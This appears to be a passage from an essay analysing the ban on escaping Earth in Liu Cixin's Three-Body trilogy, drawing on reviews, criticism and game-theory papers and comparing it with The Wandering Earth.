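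Any navy would forbid what Zhang did, with or without a law against Escapism. His defenders can point out that he took one ship out of nearly two thousand, about a twentieth of one per cent of the fleet, and that even with the four pursuers the loss is only a quarter of one per cent. But a fleet can't let every captain who feels certain of defeat act on it. Another officer might be just as sure as Zhang and be wrong, and if a few hundred captains left, they could cause the defeat they predicted. The ban goes further and rules out the decent version of his plan, in which he would have asked for 2,000 volunteers.

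A commenter on Mowshowitz's review doubts a different part of the story. The commenter argues that even if dying together were official policy, some sufficiently powerful people would prepare their own escape, unless future surveillance made that impossible. The early reports that the United States and Russia were secretly planning to flee support this. Timing is a better answer to the objection than surveillance, because the sophons report to Trisolaris and not to the police. In Year 3 the powerful expect to die long before anyone can build a starship, and by Year 205 they see nothing to run from. Hibernation weakens this answer, because a rich man could have slept through the wait, but he would have woken, like Zhang, without a starship and would have needed someone to trust him with one.

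## How the ban lasts, and whether the plot is fair to it

Seven warships escape the Doomsday Battle in two widely separated groups. One consists of Zhang Beihai's *Natural Selection* and its four pursuers, and the other of *Quantum* and *Bronze Age*. Their crews' actions in what the novels call the Battle of Darkness then persuade Earth that it was right to forbid flight.

None of the ships set out with supplies for a voyage to another star. The group of five has too little fuel and too few spare parts for every ship to get there. One ship might manage it by taking everything, but it couldn't also carry the other four crews. Officers on all five ships work this out separately, and then realise that the others must have worked it out too. *Ultimate Law* fires first, with bombs that kill people by low-frequency sound and leave a ship's stores intact. Zhang Beihai was seconds away from attacking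 the others himself. In *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, Chenchen Zhang describes him smiling as he dies, because he believes the battle marks the birth of a "new human". *Blue Space* survives because its crew had already put on spacesuits and pumped out the air, and it destroys *Ultimate Law*. About 8,000 people die in this group. In the other, smaller group, *Bronze Age* destroys *Quantum*.

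The "survival game" analysed in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) doesn't model this battle. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) describes the game's players as Earth and Trisolaris, each facing unknown civilisations that may destroy it if it reveals its position. The ships already know where the others are, and their problem is a shortage of supplies. This is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because if all five crews hold back, they all run out. Any agreement would have to name the crews that will die, which is the selection problem again, except that the losers are now armed. Even a fair lottery would work only if the four losing crews handed over their fuel.

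### The trial of *Bronze Age*

According to SuperSummary, the crew of *Bronze Age* decide to return to Earth fourteen years later. Chenchen Zhang says that Earth tricks them into coming back. These accounts can both be true, because the crew decide to return after Earth has promised them a welcome. The authorities arrest everyone on board and try them for crimes against humanity, which is also how Springer classifies Escapism. One commander tells the court that people lost in space need "only five minutes to reach totalitarianism".

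Earth concludes that flight destroys people's humanity. The trial supports a narrower conclusion, that crews with no way home and too few supplies may kill one another. The ban partly caused the shortage in the larger group. A captain who has to steal his ship can't first stock it for a voyage to another star, and *Natural Selection* burned much of its fuel getting away. The ban explains less about *Quantum* and *Bronze Age*, which were running from the probe. Even a legal expedition could unexpectedly run short of supplies centuries from help, so Earth's fear isn't foolish.

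### How the fugitives help free Earth

Someone aboard *Bronze Age* warns *Blue Space* not to come home. Earth sends the warship *Gravity* after *Blue Space*, accompanied by Trisolaran probes because the two civilisations are now at peace.

The peace ends when Cheng Xin takes over the broadcast threat from Luo Ji. According to Chenchen Zhang, the Trisolarans had put Luo Ji's "degree of deterrence" at about 90 per cent and hers at 10. The Trisolarans attack at once, and she doesn't send the broadcast. They order almost everyone to move to Australia and then cut the power to the farms there, leaving people to fight over food until a second fleet arrives four years later.

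*Gravity* also carries a transmitter, so the probes escorting it are supposed to destroy it. The probes fail because *Blue Space* has come across a pocket of four-dimensional space. From there its crew can reach inside a sealed object, much as a person looking down at a drawn circle can touch its centre without crossing the line. The crew disable the probes and board *Gravity*, and the two crews vote to send the broadcast. According to SuperSummary, the Trisolarans abandon Earth completely now that their own planet is exposed.

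If nobody had fled, *Blue Space* would have been in formation at the Doomsday Battle, and the probe would probably have destroyed it. *Gravity* would have had no reason to be so far from home. But this is luck and gives little support to the policy of fleeing, since nobody left Earth in order to rescue it. The broadcast also exposes the Solar System. Before long, people turn on the crews who freed them, and the ban survives.

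### Why governments forbid lightspeed ships

Humanity now has to expect an attack from an unknown civilisation. Dam reports that Navarro and Pereau treat this danger as a volunteer's dilemma among *N* civilisations. In the standard version of that game, every player gains *v* if somebody destroys the exposed planet, but whoever attacks loses *c*, so each would rather someone else did it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player stays idle with a probability *q* that makes attacking and waiting equally attractive, which requires *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup> = *c*/*v*. The chance that nobody attacks is *q*<sup>*N*</sup>, which approaches *c*/*v* as *N* grows. If *c* is a tenth of *v*, the chance of at least one attack falls towards 90% as *N* grows, but never below it.

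Governments consider three responses. They can build space cities behind Jupiter and the other giant planets. They can try to surround the Solar System with a "black domain", a region where light travels so slowly that nothing can leave. Other civilisations would then see the Solar System as harmless. Or they can build lightspeed ships. They choose the space cities, make little progress on the black domain, and prohibit the ships.

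Some reasons for the prohibition are familiar from the first ban. The ships couldn't take everyone, and Chenchen Zhang reports a fear, made vivid by the false alarm, that the super-rich would abuse the technology. She also mentions concern about what wandering in space does to people, now that Earth has heard about the Battle of Darkness. Mowshowitz finds two more arguments in the novel, that the research would distract people from solving problems at home and that it would raise unfair hopes.

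Another reason, unrelated to Escapism, is that a lightspeed engine leaves a lasting trail in space, from which a distant observer would learn that somebody nearby had advanced technology. Berard (2018), in *The Dark Forest and Its Discontents*, lists the danger of alerting powerful neighbours among Cheng Xin's own reasons for opposing the engines, along with the risk of civil war. This is a better argument than the one about the super-rich, because public ownership of the ships could limit abuse by the rich but wouldn't hide a trail. But it is weaker than it looks, because the Solar System's position is already public.

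### Wade and Cheng Xin

Thomas Wade, Cheng Xin's former boss at an intelligence agency, thinks the shelters will probably fail. He had wanted the deterrence post, and the Trisolarans estimated his degree of deterrence at 100 per cent. Cheng Xin is now very rich from selling rights in a star that an admirer once bought for her. Wade asks her to hand over her company so that he can research lightspeed travel. She agrees on condition that he wake her from hibernation and return control to her if the work ever threatens human life.

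Decades later, Wade wakes Cheng Xin. His team has made the breakthrough, but the government intends to shut the project down, and he has armed his followers with antimatter bullets that could destroy whole space cities. He asks her to let him fight. He tells her that people lose much if they lose their human nature, but "if we lose our bestial nature, we lose everything". Cheng Xin chooses human nature and orders him to surrender. Wade keeps his promise, and the government executes him.

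Cheng Xin refuses a war here rather than lightspeed travel itself, which she had handed over her company to pay for. The war could kill millions of people immediately, while the attack it would protect against might not come for centuries, or might come in a form the shelters could withstand. Berard notes that survivors later tell Cheng Xin nobody could have known which choice was right. The ban also narrowed her options, because Wade would have needed no soldiers if his research had been legal.

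### The repeal and the shield nobody built

The builders of the shelters expect an attacker to fire a projectile at the Sun, as one did at a star in the Trisolaran system. The attacker notices that the giant planets would shield the areas behind them, so it picks another weapon, which collapses space from three dimensions to two. The collapse spreads so fast that only a ship travelling at the speed of light can outrun it.

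The government repeals the laws against Escapism, but by then there are almost no ships to escape in. According to Chenchen Zhang, Luo Ji had gathered the scientists arrested with Wade and successfully continued their work. One ship with their engine escapes, carrying Cheng Xin and AA. Mowshowitz adds that other ships try to destroy it on the way, which suggests that the feeling behind the ban persisted after the repeal.

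The forbidden engines might also have protected the people who stayed. An engine leaves a trail of damaged space where light travels more slowly. Enough trails around the Solar System could have formed the black domain that governments had failed to create by other means. The governments wanted to cut the speed of light to 16.7 kilometres a second, the launch speed a spacecraft needs to leave the Solar System from Earth. Since nothing can travel faster than light, no ship or weapon could then have come out, which would have signalled to other civilisations that humanity was harmless. *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* (Whitman Cobb, 2021) treats this kind of declaration as one of the trilogy's four main strategies, alongside deterrence.

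A black domain would have confined humanity permanently. Mowshowitz expects that humanity would accept this, but says he would proudly vote against it. Because a black domain treats everyone alike, it should have appealed to people who insisted that either everyone or no one should leave. They had as good a reason as the Escapists to fund the engines, but nobody knew this when governments banned the research. Even if the research had been legal, engineers would have needed to build enough ships in time.

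### How the ban locks itself in

At first, the United Nations could quickly undo the ban by repealing the law. Once the ban has stopped research, repeal is no longer enough, because Wade's team needs decades to make an engine work and the final attack allows far less time than that. A government that waits for proof that it needs the ships will therefore have too little time left to build them.

A government that is serious about stopping escape has a reason to ban lightspeed research as well as departure. Governments could have forbidden only departure, but a working engine would have made that ban much harder to enforce, since no one could catch the first crew to steal a lightspeed ship.

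Public opinion also makes an early repeal unlikely. The Battle of Darkness and the false alarm are evidence about badly organised flight, but people treat them as evidence about all flight. Nobody can make a well-organised attempt for comparison, because it would be illegal.

Earth also hears mostly about failure. *Bronze Age* returns and its crew stands trial, so everyone learns what they did. The crews of *Blue Space* and *Gravity* found several societies around other stars, but Earth doesn't find out. A successful colony has good reason to keep quiet, since revealing its location invites attack. The people who could lift the ban are therefore least likely to hear the best evidence against it.

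The lock-in is never complete, since Wade's and Luo Ji's projects both continue despite the law. But illegal projects have to stay small. Their work saves two people, while creating a black domain would have required a fleet.

### Is the plot fair to the ban?

The story seems to condemn the ban about as thoroughly as a story can, but if Liu had plotted it differently, governments could have made the same decisions on the same evidence and looked wise. If he had chosen an attack on the Sun, as everyone in the story expected, the shelters might have held, and the ban would look like a sensible way to keep people working on them. He also made an engine useful for saving a few people turn out to be the key to protecting everybody.

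The threat that makes staying so dangerous is also an assumption. In the novels, a civilisation that finds another should destroy it. Dam proves that facts about the neighbour alone can't establish this rule when unseen third parties might attack, help or retaliate. In one of his examples, the neighbour is known to be hostile. Striking is guaranteed to be the better choice, whatever else the striker believes, only if the striker puts the chance of a third party acting at about 44% or less over two further rounds. Over two hundred rounds, the limit falls to about 4%. Dam concludes that the case for striking needs more premises than it usually gets, not that restraint is safer. Anyone using Liu's universe to judge the ban needs those premises too.

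Chenchen Zhang criticizes the novel on political grounds, arguing that Liu groups humanity, morality and democracy with destruction, and animality, reason and autocracy with survival. She objects that he has arranged the world so that decent choices get people killed and only ruthless ones save them, and she calls its "sociopolitical imagination" impoverished, though she doesn't think he endorses totalitarianism. The treatment of the ban supports her criticism. For centuries the choice is between forbidding escape and seizing a ship by force, and no one seriously tries a public lottery or a publicly owned fleet.

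Zhang also connects the pattern with gender. Cheng Xin stands for compassion, and Chinese techno-nationalists online use her as proof that concern for equality leads to ruin. Berard also sees the book's central conflict as a woman's compassion against the cold logic of men, though he says that Liu doesn't condemn Cheng Xin. The World of Chinese compares the later part of the novel to a morality play. Springer, in his conversation with McCombs on Fiction Unbound, says the lesson changes at the very end. He finds Cheng Xin's idealism vindicated when she gives up the matter of her private universe so that the main one can be reborn. This ending complicates Zhang's reading, but the sacrifice comes too late to help anyone in the Solar System.

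Liu has judged Cheng Xin more harshly outside the book than Berard thinks he does in it. In an interview that Chenchen Zhang quotes, he says she cares only about "the peace of her own conscience", and that sacrificing one's conscience is much harder than sacrificing one's life. At a public event in 2007, he asked the historian Jiang Xiaoyuan to imagine that the two of them and the woman chairing the discussion were the last people alive, and that the men could survive only by eating her. Jiang said he wouldn't do it, and Liu called that irresponsible. The example has the same flaw as the plot, because Liu rules out every other way to survive before he asks the question.

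Mowshowitz finds it hard to believe that humanity would so consistently punish whoever tries to save it, though he has no trouble believing in the Great Ravine. Some commenters on his review think the punishment is realistic too. One cites the Battle of Tumu in 1449, when an inexperienced Ming emperor under the influence of a eunuch led an army into the steppe and lost 200,000 men within two weeks. Another says that politicians win votes through populism and lose them by solving hard problems. The same commenter thinks Liu's crowds are too consistent, and that real ones would execute one saviour and celebrate the next for no good reason.

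That last point seems right to me as a criticism of the ban's long life.

A Ming emperor foolishly lost an army at Tumu, but officials put a new emperor on the throne and successfully defended Beijing the same autumn. The ban on escapism outlasts several forms of government, so stupidity alone can't explain it. Lock-in explains part of its persistence, but not why no large country ever abandons the ban.

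### Liu's other escape story

Liu had already written about leaving the Solar System in *The Wandering Earth*, a novella from 2000. The Sun is about to flare up and destroy the Earth, and humanity divides over what to do. One party wants to leave in spaceships, and the other wants to fit the planet with enormous engines and push it to another star, a journey of 2,500 years. The second party wins. It argues mainly that a ship's small, sealed ecosystem would be too fragile to last the journey, while the Earth's is large enough to survive.

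Moving the planet takes everyone along, so nobody has to choose who may board, though smaller versions of that choice still come up. When molten rock breaks into an underground city, people leave in order of age, youngest first, and the narrator's mother dies because her turn comes too late. People in this story can agree on a rule and stick to it even when they will die for it, which the Trisolarans' agent in *The Dark Forest* says humans will never do.

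Later, many people come to believe that the Sun is healthy and that the government invented the danger. They rebel, and leave the last 5,000 defenders of the project to freeze to death on the ice. Soon afterwards the Sun flares up, as the government had predicted. Keeping everyone together is therefore the right policy in the novella but fatal in the trilogy. In both stories, a majority turns on a group of people shortly before events prove them right. Liu seems to hold a low opinion of crowds under pressure more firmly than any view about leaving Earth.

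Liu himself favours travelling into space. In *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (People's Daily, 2026), he hopes that humanity will "travel ever farther into space", to Mars, the asteroid belt and the moons of Jupiter, although he doubts that humans could spread into the wider universe without help from AI. He describes the trilogy's darker themes as narrative devices meant to engage readers, and says he might hesitate to include some of them now.

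Liu has also traced the darkness to his time as an engineer for a power company. In 2015 he told *Beijing Youth Daily* that the company's plants had faced closure after China promised at the Copenhagen climate talks to reduce emissions. The company had 2,000 employees, and a large new plant would have room for only 400. The talks took place in December 2009, more than a year after *The Dark Forest* came out, so the experience better explains the darkness of *Death's End* than that of the earlier novel, where the ban begins.
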